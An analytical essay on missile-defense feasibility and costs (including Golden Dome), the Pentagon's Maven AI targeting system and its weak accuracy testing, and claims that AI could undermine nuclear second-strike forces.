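In 2003 the APS published another study, on boost-phase defense against a few missiles from a country such as North Korea or Iran. It covered roughly the next 10 to 15 years and included the kinetic interceptors that the 1987 panel had left out. One of its leaders was Frederick Lamb, an astrophysicist at the University of Illinois.

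Much of the analysis was about time. As FPRI explains, the study assumed that clouds could hide a missile until it reached an altitude of 7 kilometers, which takes about 45 seconds for a liquid-fueled missile and 30 for a solid-fueled one. The defender then needs another 20 or 15 seconds to work out where the missile is going. Interceptors can therefore leave their satellites only 65 or 45 seconds after launch. Ignoring the time it takes to accelerate, an interceptor's reach is

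reach = speed × (burn time − release time)

The study's standard interceptor flew at 4 kilometers per second. Using burn times that FPRI gives for North Korea's liquid-fueled Hwasong-15 and Russia's solid-fueled Topol, the reach is

4 × (289 − 65) = 896 kilometers

4 × (186 − 45) = 564 kilometers

The number of satellites needed is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the interceptors' reach, so defending against the solid-fueled missile requires about 2.5 times as many. The study concluded that a space-based defense against even a few missiles would take a thousand or more interceptors. It also found that boost-phase defense against solid-fueled missiles was unlikely to be practical wherever the interceptors were based. North Korea has since tested a solid-fueled intercontinental missile.

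Lamb also chaired the ten-member group that wrote the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), which first appeared in 2022. The members included physicists from Los Alamos and Livermore, and Laura Grego of MIT and the Union of Concerned Scientists was one of the two co-chairs. Outside experts reviewed the draft, and the APS Council approved its release.

The group asked whether American defenses could stop one North Korean missile, or ten launched in rapid succession, at any time in the next 15 years. It left out missiles with multiple or maneuvering warheads and did not consider Russia or China. Even so, it judged that the capabilities of current systems "are low and will likely remain low" throughout that period. It also found that, after more than 65 years and about $400 billion, no American system had been shown to be effective against a realistic attack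 by intercontinental missiles.

Leaving out the harder threats makes this finding stronger, since a defense that cannot handle North Korea's simpler missiles will not handle Russia's. But the group also did not assess whether a weak defense might still be useful for deterrence or bargaining. Supporters of a limited defense can accept the group's technical findings and still disagree with its members about policy.

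### Golden Dome and its two prices

President Trump ordered a new national missile defense on 27 January 2025. The order covered attacks by any country, including Russia and China, and called for interceptors in orbit. In May he said the system, by then called Golden Dome, would take about three years to build and would finish the job Reagan had started. He put its success rate at "very close to 100 percent", according to 404 Media's *Scientists Explain Why Trump's $175 Billion Golden Dome Is a Fantasy*.

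The main official and outside cost estimates for Golden Dome differ far more than the corrected estimates of laser satellites did. The table draws on NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026) and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Secrecy Poses Challenge for Estimating Costs*.

| Source of estimate | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Trump, May 2025 | $175 billion | The whole system |
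| Congressional Budget Office (CBO), May 2025 | Up to $542 billion | Only the parts in space, over 20 years |
| American Enterprise Institute, 2025 | $250 billion to $2.4 trillion | A range of possible systems |
| General Michael Guetlein, the programme's director, 2026 | $185 billion | The Pentagon's own design, over 10 years |
| CBO, May 2026 | $1.2 trillion | A system that broadly meets Trump's order, over 20 years |

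The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) says that CBO could not estimate the cost of the Pentagon's design because the Pentagon had not released it. CBO instead designed its own system based on the wording of Trump's order. Space-based interceptors account for about 60 percent of that system's estimated cost.

TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* quotes the details. CBO wanted to fire two interceptors at each of ten missiles launched almost together, so 20 interceptors must be within reach at all times. This takes 7,800 in orbit, an absentee ratio of 390. Carter's lasers, with their much longer reach, had a ratio of about ten. At $22 million each, the first 7,800 cost

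7,800 × $22 million ≈ $172 billion

which is nearly the whole of Guetlein's budget. Air resistance brings the satellites down after about five years, so keeping 7,800 in orbit for 20 years takes roughly 30,000. With development and operations, the space layer comes to $743 billion.

Most of the gap between the CBO and Pentagon estimates comes from CBO's inclusion of a space layer and its use of a 20-year period. Without the space layer, CBO's total falls from $1,191 billion to $448 billion. Halving that to cover ten years gives $224 billion. The actual ten-year figure would be higher, since most of the equipment has to be bought early, but it would be much closer to the Pentagon's $185 billion. CBO suggested that the Pentagon was planning a smaller system, expected money from other accounts, or both.

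Dropping the space layer is a real possibility. Guetlein told Congress that if boost-phase interception from space "is not affordable and scalable, we will not produce it", according to The Cipher Brief's *Costly Illusion of Golden Dome*. In that case, $185 billion might be a reasonable price, but the system would be less than what Trump ordered.

Some of CBO's assumptions were optimistic. FPRI's modeling suggests that CBO allowed only about 15 seconds between a missile's launch and the interceptor's departure, which leaves almost no time for a human decision. Waiting 45 seconds instead would require nearly 50 percent more interceptors against the Topol in the earlier example. The number of interceptors needed also depends on the size of the attack. Scientific American reports that Todd Harrison, a defense budget analyst, calculated that about 1,900 interceptors could keep two within reach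 of a single missile launched anywhere on earth.

Guetlein objected that CBO scaled up the cost of older systems designed to protect small areas and ignored newer technology such as AI and directed energy. David Mosher, who directs CBO's national security analysis, agreed that new technology might lower some costs over time. But he said CBO used existing systems because their costs are known, and that high-energy lasers in space were not a near-term option.

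### Lamb and Grego's case, and the reply

In *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, Lamb and Grego (2026) see no prospect of the full system that Trump ordered working in the foreseeable future, because it would have to destroy hundreds or thousands of missiles or warheads despite decoys and new weapons designed to get around it. CBO likewise reports that Russia or China could overwhelm even the $1.2 trillion system with the missiles they already have.

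Most of Lamb and Grego's article is about the smaller attacks that some experts want to defend against instead. North Korea may soon be able to launch 20 missiles with several warheads each. A Russian submarine acting without orders could launch 16 missiles with about 100 warheads, and a limited Russian or Chinese strike meant to coerce the United States might involve a dozen missiles with 60 warheads. All three attacks involve more than the ten missiles that CBO's space layer could engage at once, so ground-based interceptors would have to deal with the rest. Lamb and Grego expect that for the next 15 years the existing ground-based system will cope with only a small number of missiles carrying simple countermeasures.

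That last judgment comes from the APS report they had led, and the word "financially" goes beyond that report, which did not consider how much the country should spend. Their argument may still be right, but it is not a second independent review.

Launching satellites has become much cheaper since the 1980s, as supporters point out, and this removes one of the main objections to Brilliant Pebbles. SpaceX now keeps more than 10,000 Starlink satellites in orbit, and FPRI puts the price of a commercial Falcon 9 launch at about $4,200 per kilogram. But CBO had already assumed $500 per kilogram, and launch still came to less than 5 percent of the space layer's cost, so even free launches would save less than $40 billion of the $743 billion. Analysts had made the same point a year earlier in Albon (2025), *Golden Dome costs driven by interceptors, not launch, analysts say*.

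Cheaper interceptors would help far more. At $5 million each instead of $22 million, 30,000 interceptors would cost $150 billion instead of $660 billion, but nobody has shown that factories can build them at that price. Even if they could, the attacker would still have a large cost advantage in adding missiles. CBO's space layer costs an average of $74 billion for each of the ten missiles it can engage at once, and an attacker can add an eleventh for far less.

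The case for a partial defense is stronger. Guetlein said in September 2026 that Golden Dome would first defend against a rogue state or a "coercive decapitation" attack (a surprise strike on US leaders). An accidental launch is easier still to defend against, because nobody is trying to defeat the defense. Hoffman's 1983 argument also applies, since a country planning a small strike cannot be sure which warheads will get through. *Missile Defense Reimagined*, an article from the US Air Force's Air University, accepts that Golden Dome might offer limited protection against rogue states and reassure allies, but warns that it could upset the balance with Russia and China unless the United States shows restraint.

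However, the Pentagon plans to finish this first stage by 2028, mainly by connecting existing systems, including the defenses that the APS group rated poorly against North Korea. So even a partial defense, though much less demanding than the one Trump promised, requires better performance than the military has demonstrated.

### What reviewers can see

By late 2026, Golden Dome had produced some test results, mostly on components and software. The first large-scale tests checked command software and the links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that twelve companies had also passed the first of four rounds in a prize contest for space-based interceptors. That round tested components on the ground, and not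 every company had to demonstrate the same things. In the next round, which starts in 2027, companies must fly an interceptor to a chosen point in space, and each team that succeeds will receive $126 million.

Paying for demonstrated results is a good way to find out which components work. But reaching a chosen point is easier than hitting a missile that is still accelerating, and the contest provides little evidence of how thousands of interceptors would perform together.

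Golden Dome's funding is less certain. Congress had paid for the programme through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the majority party pass spending without votes from the other side. In November 2026 the Republican-led Senate Appropriations Committee sharply cut the $17 billion request in a draft bill and said that relying on reconciliation "threatens" the programme's success (Lawrence, 2026, *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*). The same week, the programme's deputy director, Marcia Holmes, said work was continuing with money the Pentagon had already committed (DefenseScoop, 2026, *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues*).

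Independent reviewers of Golden Dome have had much less access than reviewers of SDI had in the 1980s. SDIO gave the APS panel secret briefings, and OTA staff worked with classified evidence. *‘There is no Golden Dome’ unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns* (Novelly, 2026) reports that the Pentagon barred officials from talking about Golden Dome in 2025. CBO asked for briefings and did not get them. In August 2026 Mosher said that everything he knew about the actual design came from published reports, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Meanwhile, Guetlein had not let CBO see the design and was dismissing its estimate for not matching it.

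CBO received its first briefing on 24 September, five days before Mosher testified at a Senate hearing. *Senators question Golden Dome feasibility* (Novelly, 2026) describes senators and outside analysts at the hearing as still not knowing what the system could do. Deb Fischer, a Republican from Nebraska, told a CBO official that she wanted "more informed analysis in the future". CBO can provide it only if the Golden Dome office keeps sharing its plans.

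## What the Pentagon claims and measures about its AI systems

The Pentagon was already making large promises about AI in 1983, the year Reagan announced SDI. That October its research agency, DARPA, published a plan for the Strategic Computing Program, which was supposed to produce self-driving vehicles, an electronic assistant for pilots and computers that helped commanders manage battles. *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI* (Salisbury 2020) reports that DARPA spent more than $1 billion on the program in ten years. Speech recognition and language processing did find military and commercial uses, but the general-purpose AI that was the plan's top goal never appeared. Machine vision also fell short, because programs could not interpret images as quickly or accurately as people, and a program designed for one setting did not work in another. The Pentagon tried machine vision again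 in 2017, and troops now use the resulting system in war.

### What Maven does

The Pentagon started Project Maven because its drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. Engineers trained computer-vision models to pick out people and vehicles, and the first models were in use in Somalia by the end of 2017. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of journalist Katrina Manson's history of the project, reports that special forces in Somalia at first found the software so useless that they disconnected it. Later it sometimes helped, and during one raid it spotted a person hiding in bushes whom all the human observers had missed. But more than half of its detections were still wrong.

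The models now feed a much larger platform, the Maven Smart System, whose main contractor is the data company Palantir. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the software combines data from satellites, drones, radar and other sources on one map. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, was using 179 sources in 2024. Computer-vision models draw yellow boxes around possible targets, and a user checks them. The software then uses distance, time and fuel to compare the weapons that could strike a target. The user chooses one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. Language models answer questions about the data and look for patterns in thousands of detections.

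Maven had about 20,000 users in May 2025. By September 2026 it had more than 100,000, according to a Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. These figures show that the software is popular and probably convenient, but they don't measure how often its yellow boxes are right.

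### The claims about speed

The Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed much of the system in a series of exercises. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) reports that a team of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of an Iraq War targeting team of more than 2,000. Probasco interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and watched one of the exercises. But she was studying how the Army built the software and deliberately left out the details of its use, so readers cannot tell whether "performance" meant the number of targets, the speed or the share that were correct.

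Army leaders hoped that Maven would eventually let them make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour. Decisions to dismiss a target count too, so this was not a plan for 1,000 strikes an hour. If 20 people did all the work, each decision would get

20 × 3,600 / 1,000 = 72 seconds

of one person's time. That may be plenty for a tank in an empty field, but not for a building that could contain civilians.

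Manson says the system could handle about 1,000 targets a day before the military added language models and 5,000 a day afterwards, according to GZERO Media (2026). The higher rate averages about one target every 17 seconds over 24 hours.

The largest public example is the 2026 war against Iran. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that Central Command used Maven and Anthropic's language model Claude to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day.

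Estimates of how much Maven contributed to this pace are hard to reconcile. CSIS calls 1,000 targets in a day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, which implies a previous limit of about 100. Kane and Chaudhry write that the pace was more than double that of the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which suggests an earlier pace of several hundred a day. One comparison may count targets that analysts process and the other targets that aircraft and missiles hit. The number of strikes also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are available, so the software cannot account for all of the increase.

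### Sixty percent against 84 percent

The most recent public measurements of Maven's accuracy date from 2024. In tests with the 18th Airborne Corps, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. The figures became public through journalism, not a published test report. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI that summarizes Bloomberg's reporting, gives the figures and adds that Maven's training data came mostly from deserts and that its success rate fell in other environments. Neither this article nor Kane and Chaudhry give the number of objects in the tests, the weather, the time the analysts had, or whether the analysts were using Maven themselves.

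The types of error matter even more. Suppose an area contains 100 rocket launchers and 10,000 civilian trucks, and Maven finds 60 of the launchers. If it also mistakes one truck in 100 for a launcher, it draws 160 boxes, 100 of them around civilian trucks. If it mistakes only one truck in 1,000, it draws 70 boxes, 10 of them around civilian trucks. Someone could describe Maven as 60 percent accurate in both cases, although it is far more dangerous in the first.

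The comparison with analysts can also make Maven look worse than it is. An executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. Having Maven find 60 percent of the launchers in images that no analyst would have opened is much better than leaving those images unreviewed.

People are supposed to check what Maven finds, so the relevant accuracy is that of the software and its users combined. Suppose Maven draws 1,000 boxes, 600 right and 400 wrong, and a reviewer judges 84 percent of each kind correctly. The table shows the results if the reviewer checks all, half, or none of the boxes.

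| What the reviewer does | Correct boxes approved | Wrong boxes approved | Share of approved boxes that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examines every box | 504 | 64 | 89 percent |
| Examines half and approves the rest unseen | 552 | 232 | 70 percent |
| Approves everything | 600 | 400 | 60 percent |

In this illustrative example, wrong approvals can rise from 64 to 400 just because the same reviewer, using the same software, is in a hurry, so testing the software alone is a poor way to predict results in war. One officer described accepting Maven's suggestions in rapid succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Manson told GZERO Media that the military's ability to cross-check targets was quietly eroding as the process sped up. Critics at a hearing in Washington in September 2026 also warned that AI might find targets faster than people can verify them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting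 may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

People can trust a machine too much even after it has been tested for years. In 2003, Patriot air-defense batteries in Iraq shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The batteries were operating mostly automatically, and the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, later found that the operators had no way to question the sensor data. The Patriot was a mature system with a narrow task, so more thorough testing of the machine might not have prevented the shootdowns.

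A better test would have analysts do the same task with and without Maven, at the pace of a real campaign, and count both kinds of error. CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* calls this an "uplift study" and compares it to a randomized trial in medicine.

### What newer evidence adds

Maven's models have probably improved since 2024, but the public evidence for this is weak. CSIS's guide to Maven says that "by all accounts" the system's performance has improved dramatically, and that it speeds up decisions without sacrificing rigor. The guide gives no new accuracy figure, and much of its information comes from Palantir's documents and demonstrations. Kane and Chaudhry write that nobody outside the programme can tell whether the gap between Maven and human analysts has closed, widened or reversed.

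In November 2026 the monitoring group Airwars published *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation of Maven's first years that found no evidence that the software had reduced harm to civilians in Somalia. The Intercept ran the story under the headline *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. That timing does not prove that Maven caused the deaths, since a rise could also come from more strikes or looser rules for approving them. Outsiders would need to know which strikes Maven assisted to separate these causes. But the investigation does challenge the Pentagon's claim that AI makes strikes more precise, because the Pentagon should have evidence for that claim.

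One case in the investigation shows how an accurate detection can still lead to a mistaken attack. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a nearby vehicle that American observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two people died, and a third lost an arm. The survivor said that he and his two friends were farm workers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. Maven's detection would have counted as correct in an accuracy test, even though the system had not established who was in the vehicle.

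An American strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab during the 2026 war killed 156 people, including 120 children. The strike immediately raised questions about AI. In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, Livingstone (2026) reports a Ukrainian drone developer's view that it exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. Although Kane and Chaudhry are critical of the Pentagon's testing, they write that the evidence so far points to outdated intelligence and disconnected databases rather than a specific AI error. If so, better-connected databases might have prevented the strike, while a faster targeting system could have passed the old information along more quickly.

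### The rules for testing in 2026

The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, set out its AI strategy in a memorandum dated 9 January. In it, Secretary Pete Hegseth writes that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He directs the Chief Digital and AI Office, which manages the department's AI work, to arrange with vendors for the newest models to be deployable within 30 days of their public release, and he makes this capability a "primary procurement criterion".

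The memorandum lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where officials must eliminate "blockers". A new Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. The board can't waive the testing that is required by law, and the memorandum also calls for constant experiments with troops. But it mainly orders measurements of speed, use and "mission impact", along with benchmarks for "model objectivity", meaning freedom from ideological bias. It doesn't require an error rate. Officials are supposed to base funding decisions mainly on use and mission impact, so a programme could do well because many people use it, even if nobody has checked how often it misleads them.

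The strategy also created seven "pace-setting projects", including one to develop AI agents for tasks from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. Each project was supposed to give a first demonstration within six months. Kane and Chaudhry report that the department missed this deadline and had not commented on the projects' status by mid-August.

In June President Trump signed a broader memorandum for the military and the intelligence agencies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) makes "assurance" one of its four main policies, alongside faster adoption. It requires AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and requires the agencies to test them. It defines robustness as maintaining performance under varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions", so a vision model that works only in deserts would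 not count as robust.

The memorandum gave officials 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing AI to the White House, and 90 days to draw up a plan for computing facilities that should include an AI test range, if Congress provides the money. Kane and Chaudhry say that the memorandum requires the military to deploy new models within a month, but its public text contains no such deadline; the 30-day target comes from the January strategy. Kane and Chaudhry are right that the memorandum makes no single office responsible for assurance. It requires senior officials to write the test methods but doesn't specify who should apply them to a system such as Maven, or who could stop a system that fails.

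Congress tried to fill part of this gap in its defense authorization law for fiscal year 2026. The law provided for a "sandbox" in which the military can test AI safely, a team from across the department to evaluate models, and a subcommittee to settle who is accountable for AI oversight. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the department had set up none of the three by August 2026, though all the deadlines had passed. The law also ordered an AI institute at a university, but for research and training rather than routine testing.

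### The cuts to the testing office

The Pentagon already had an independent testing office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), to judge whether weapons work in realistic conditions with ordinary troops operating them. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered its staff cut by about half within seven days. He said an internal review had found redundant work that the law did not require and that slowed the delivery of weapons. The January 2026 strategy applies the same reasoning, treating testing as a possible blocker.

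Some of the office's work may well have been redundant, since the armed services run their own tests. But Kane and Chaudhry report that DOT&E has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list and has not adapted its methods to AI models that change every few months. The responsible AI unit in the Chief Digital and AI Office began developing clearer test procedures in the spring of 2026, then lost staff to a resignation programme. Kane and Chaudhry conclude that no part of the Pentagon can independently evaluate generative AI on the scale required. Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, but both writers support faster adoption and think many of the waived requirements should have been removed long ago.

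In *The Pentagon's Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma*, Schmidt, Guertin and Robert also argue for independent testing. Schmidt and Guertin both used to direct DOT&E, so they have an obvious attachment to its work, but they also know it first-hand. The paper cites a 2024 Defense Science Board study, completed before the cuts, which found a widening gap between how fast the Pentagon fields new technology and how fast it can test it. The cuts therefore worsened an existing shortage of testers.

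### Why one test is not enough

With fewer testers of its own, the Pentagon relies heavily on results from the companies that sell the models. A vendor has a reason to choose tests that its model passes. Even an honest vendor may test the wrong things, because most benchmarks use clear questions with known answers, while a commander has incomplete information and an enemy trying to deceive him. In its article on evaluation, CSIS counted 8,208 studies of benchmarks for language models in 2025, up from 54 in 2022. Only about 2 percent concerned defense, and most of those were about cyberattacks or biological weapons.

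Model updates also require testers to repeat at least some of their work with every release, because a new version of a language model may be better on average and still fail at something the old version did well. For decades the Pentagon could test a weapon thoroughly and then use the same design for years. By the failure-free-trials rule that applied to SDI's software, ruling out a failure rate of 1 percent takes 299 successful trials. If a new model arrives every 30 days, that is about ten trials a day for a single use of the model.

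The number of models is growing too. In May 2026 the Pentagon went from one approved supplier of advanced models for its most secret networks to eight. If each supplier releases a new model every three months, evaluators will have 32 models to test each year. The expansion followed a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to drop its restrictions on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Maven's language features had relied on Claude, so earlier tests of those features don't apply once another model replaces it, even if the interface looks the same.

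A system's accuracy can also change with conditions, even when its software stays the same. Soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps noticed that one of Maven's algorithms performed worse when the weather changed, and they worked with the developers to improve it. At other times they switched algorithms off when accuracy fell. The Army had hired a contractor, MORSE Corporation, to test the software continuously, and developers released improvements in 90-day cycles tied to exercises. This is much better than a single test before deployment. But missed targets are easier to identify in an exercise than in a war, because the organizers know where the targets are and can tell the soldiers what they missed.

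Continuous testing has support within the industry. Callahan (2025), in *The Practical Role of ‘Test and Evaluation’ in Military AI*, calls a single check before deployment "dangerously insufficient". He works for Scale AI, which has a commercial interest in military AI and its evaluation. He nevertheless proposes difficult tests, including teams that try to trick a system into breaking the laws of war.

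Schmidt and his colleagues recommend simulation to help testers keep up, but they caution, as OTA did about SDI, that someone has to check the simulator against reality. They also point out that in 2024 the Navy updated the combat software of AEGIS, which SDIO often cited as a precedent, on a ship at sea. Such an update can quickly correct a fault, but it can also introduce one just as quickly.

### The cost of waiting

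Supporters of faster adoption have good arguments. Before Maven, the military left some drone video unwatched, and Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project, said analysts spent 97 percent of their time getting their data together. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has said that the department has "historically not deployed AI to its full potential" (GovCIO Media, *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*).

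Ukraine is the best example of what early use can achieve. Within about three months of Russia's invasion in February 2022, the 18th Airborne Corps was regularly using Maven to find possible targets for Ukrainian forces. It passed along 70 on some days and 267 on its busiest day. If the Pentagon had waited for a finished, fully tested system, Ukraine would have gone without that help. These figures don't measure how many of the targets were correct, but Ukraine kept using the targets it was given.

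Delay may also lead to civilian deaths. An American drone strike in Kabul in 2021 killed ten civilians. Google had let its Maven contract end after its employees protested, and a member of the Maven team later wrote that the ten would have lived if Google's resistance had not delayed the use of AI on drone video. Better software might have spotted the civilians, but nobody has shown that Maven would have. In the 2019 raid in Syria, Maven contributed to a strike that reportedly killed two civilians.

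Bureaucratic delay can also make security worse. Before software can run on a government network, officials must certify that it will not endanger the network, which can take 12 to 18 months. By then the vendor has usually replaced the version they examined. Kane and Chaudhry therefore want provisional approvals and continuous monitoring. They would keep a separate test of whether the model does its job, because a program that is safe for the network can still mistake a truck for a rocket launcher.

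The strongest argument for early use is Parnas's point that military software becomes reliable only through use and correction. Maven, unlike SDI's software, can go through that process, and the improvements made for the 18th Airborne Corps show that the process works. But it depends on someone finding out afterwards which targets were wrong. Kane and Chaudhry write that nobody inside or outside the programme can say how many of Maven's identifications in the Iran campaign were correct. They cannot be sure what classified records contain, but the Pentagon has not published such a count.

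## Claims that AI will upset nuclear deterrence

Nuclear deterrence depends on each country's ability to strike back after an attack. Nikita Lalwani, a researcher interviewed by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, called this second-strike capability the "central pillar" of deterrence. Submarines and truck-mounted missiles provide much of it, and they survive mainly because an attacker cannot find them. If software like Maven's could find them reliably, a country that struck first might escape retaliation, which would undermine strategic stability.

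Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, makes one of the strongest cases that AI could do this. He is a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. By his account, a country that wanted to disarm a rival would have to:

- keep the rival from launching its missiles before the first warheads land;
- find and destroy the rival's submarines;
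- find and destroy its mobile launchers;
- destroy its missile silos;
- intercept any missiles that survive;
- overcome its own reluctance to use nuclear weapons.

Pimpale argues that these tasks have always been physically possible but too expensive, and that AI could make them affordable by the mid-2030s. As with SDI, nobody could test the whole plan without starting a war.

### Finding submarines

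The United States has tracked a rival's missile submarines before. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* (Pimpale) quotes the commander of the Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s as saying that the Navy could "know exactly where they were". The Navy used underwater microphones, attack submarines that followed the Soviet ones, and taps on Soviet communication cables. Submarines have become much quieter since then. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) reports that they are now so hard to hear that they occasionally collide.

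*Transparent Oceans?*, a 2020 study from the Australian National University, looked ahead to the 2050s and warned in its subtitle that the task of hiding submarines "may be insuperable". Pimpale expects an attacker to combine radar satellites that search for wakes, lasers on other satellites that scan below the surface, and underwater drones that follow any submarine they find.

Each method of detecting submarines has physical limits. According to *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024), a fast submarine near the surface raises waves 10 to 20 centimeters high, but one moving at 5 knots at a depth of 100 meters raises none that radar could detect. Lasers can reach about 200 meters down but cannot penetrate clouds, which are common over some of the seas where Russian and Chinese submarines patrol. Pimpale answers that an attacker could wait for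 a clear day.

A submarine's magnetic field weakens with the cube of distance, so a sensor 1,000 times more sensitive detects it only ten times as far away. That extends the range from a few hundred meters to a few kilometers. American submarines can patrol almost 300 million square kilometers of ocean. If each sensor had a range of 5 kilometers, watching all of that area continuously would take

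300,000,000 / (π × 5²) ≈ 3.8 million sensors

AI can help pick out a submarine's faint signal from noise, but it cannot produce a wake where there is none or make a magnetic field reach further. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, concludes that AI would improve detection only gradually, and only by processing the sounds that passive sonar picks up. He thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades.

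Stefanick also expects the submarines to remain secure for at least 20 years, partly because he assumes that the United States, China and Russia will improve their sensors in parallel, and that new equipment will help a country protect submarines near its own coast before it helps anyone hunt them far away. Pimpale thinks a country that leads in AI could get years ahead. He estimates that a new submarine would take at least five to seven years to build even with very advanced AI, while satellites might take only one or two. A country that fell behind could therefore be stuck with submarines designed to evade older sensors. This is a fair objection to Stefanick's assumption, but it does not remove the physical limits. Falling behind is more worrying for Russia and China, whose submarines patrol smaller and often shallower seas, than for the United States.

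### Searching for launchers among trucks

Russia and China normally keep their mobile missiles in garrisons and would send them out onto the roads in a crisis. Because of darkness and clouds, ordinary satellite cameras can see a place on land only about 30 percent of the time. Radar satellites work at night and in bad weather, and they have become much cheaper. Fetter and Sankaran put the price of some small commercial ones at $5 million to $10 million, compared with about $1 billion for each large one in a 2007 study. Each small satellite can survey only about a hundredth as much area, but a country could afford hundreds of them.

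The software then has to recognize the launchers. Suppose 100 launchers are hidden among 100,000 vehicles, and a detector flags 99 percent of the launchers and wrongly flags 1 percent of everything else. It finds

100 × 0.99 = 99 launchers

99,900 × 0.01 = 999 other vehicles

so only 9 percent of the flagged vehicles are launchers. The detector seems excellent, but there are so many ordinary vehicles that even a small error rate produces far more false alarms than real finds.

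Looking again can help a great deal. If the detector's errors are independent and the attacker counts only vehicles flagged both times, about 98 launchers and 10 other vehicles remain. But errors are often not independent, since a fuel truck that looks like a launcher in the first image will probably look like one in the next. The table's fourth row shows the effect of this, assuming that 500 of the original false alarms are trucks that the detector flags every time.

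| Situation | Launchers flagged | Other vehicles and decoys flagged | Share that are launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One look | 99 | 999 | 9 percent |
| Flagged in both of two looks | 98 | 10 | 91 percent |
| Flagged in all of three looks | 97 | Probably none | Over 99 percent |
| Three looks, with 500 trucks that always fool the detector | 97 | 500 | 16 percent |
| Three looks, with 1,000 added decoys that look exactly like launchers | 97 | 970 | 9 percent |
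| One look, with launchers disguised as ordinary trucks | 1 | 999 | 0.1 percent |

The Soviet Union worked on the last of these countermeasures in the 1980s, developing a missile launcher that looked like a common semi-truck from the outside. Disguise works better than decoys here because an attacker with enough warheads could fire at every decoy, but not at every truck in the country.

Even the best result in the table leaves three launchers unflagged. The attacker must also keep tracking the flagged ones until the warheads arrive. A launcher driving at 60 kilometers per hour could be anywhere within an area of about 2,800 square kilometers after half an hour. If the missile arrives in ten minutes, the area is about 310 square kilometers.

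Real detectors can also fail without warning. Fetter and Sankaran describe an experimental Air Force program trained to recognize a missile seen at an angle. When testers gave it images of several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right only 25 percent of the time but estimated its success rate at 90 percent. The result is from 2021, and newer models may do much better. But a model needs examples to learn from, and a rival may not reveal all its decoys and disguises before a war.

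Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, doubted that a proposed American radar system could follow Chinese launchers continuously, but did not think the launchers were guaranteed to survive. MacDonald, in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, is more confident that launchers can be protected. He finds that simple changes in how a country operates them can do this today, and that technical countermeasures could do it in the near future. Pimpale concedes that a country can build tunnels and decoys fairly quickly. In his most feasible scenario, the attacker avoids the search by striking without warning while the launchers are still in their garrisons. That plan depends much less on AI's ability to recognize trucks than on keeping months of preparation secret, which he considers the biggest uncertainty.

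### A ship detector rebuilt from a public dataset

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, showed how outsiders can check one part of such a capability. In August 2023 they found a Chinese dataset online of 608 warship images, mostly of American destroyers, with boxes drawn around the ships' radars and missile-launching cells. The account name suggested a link to ShanghaiTech University, but the researchers could not tell whether the dataset came from a military project or an ambitious student.

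In *Open-Source Assessments of AI Capabilities*, Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024) trained a popular, freely available detection model on 557 of the images. On the other 51, the model scored 0.926 out of 1 on a measure that reflects both how many of the components it found and how many of its detections were right.

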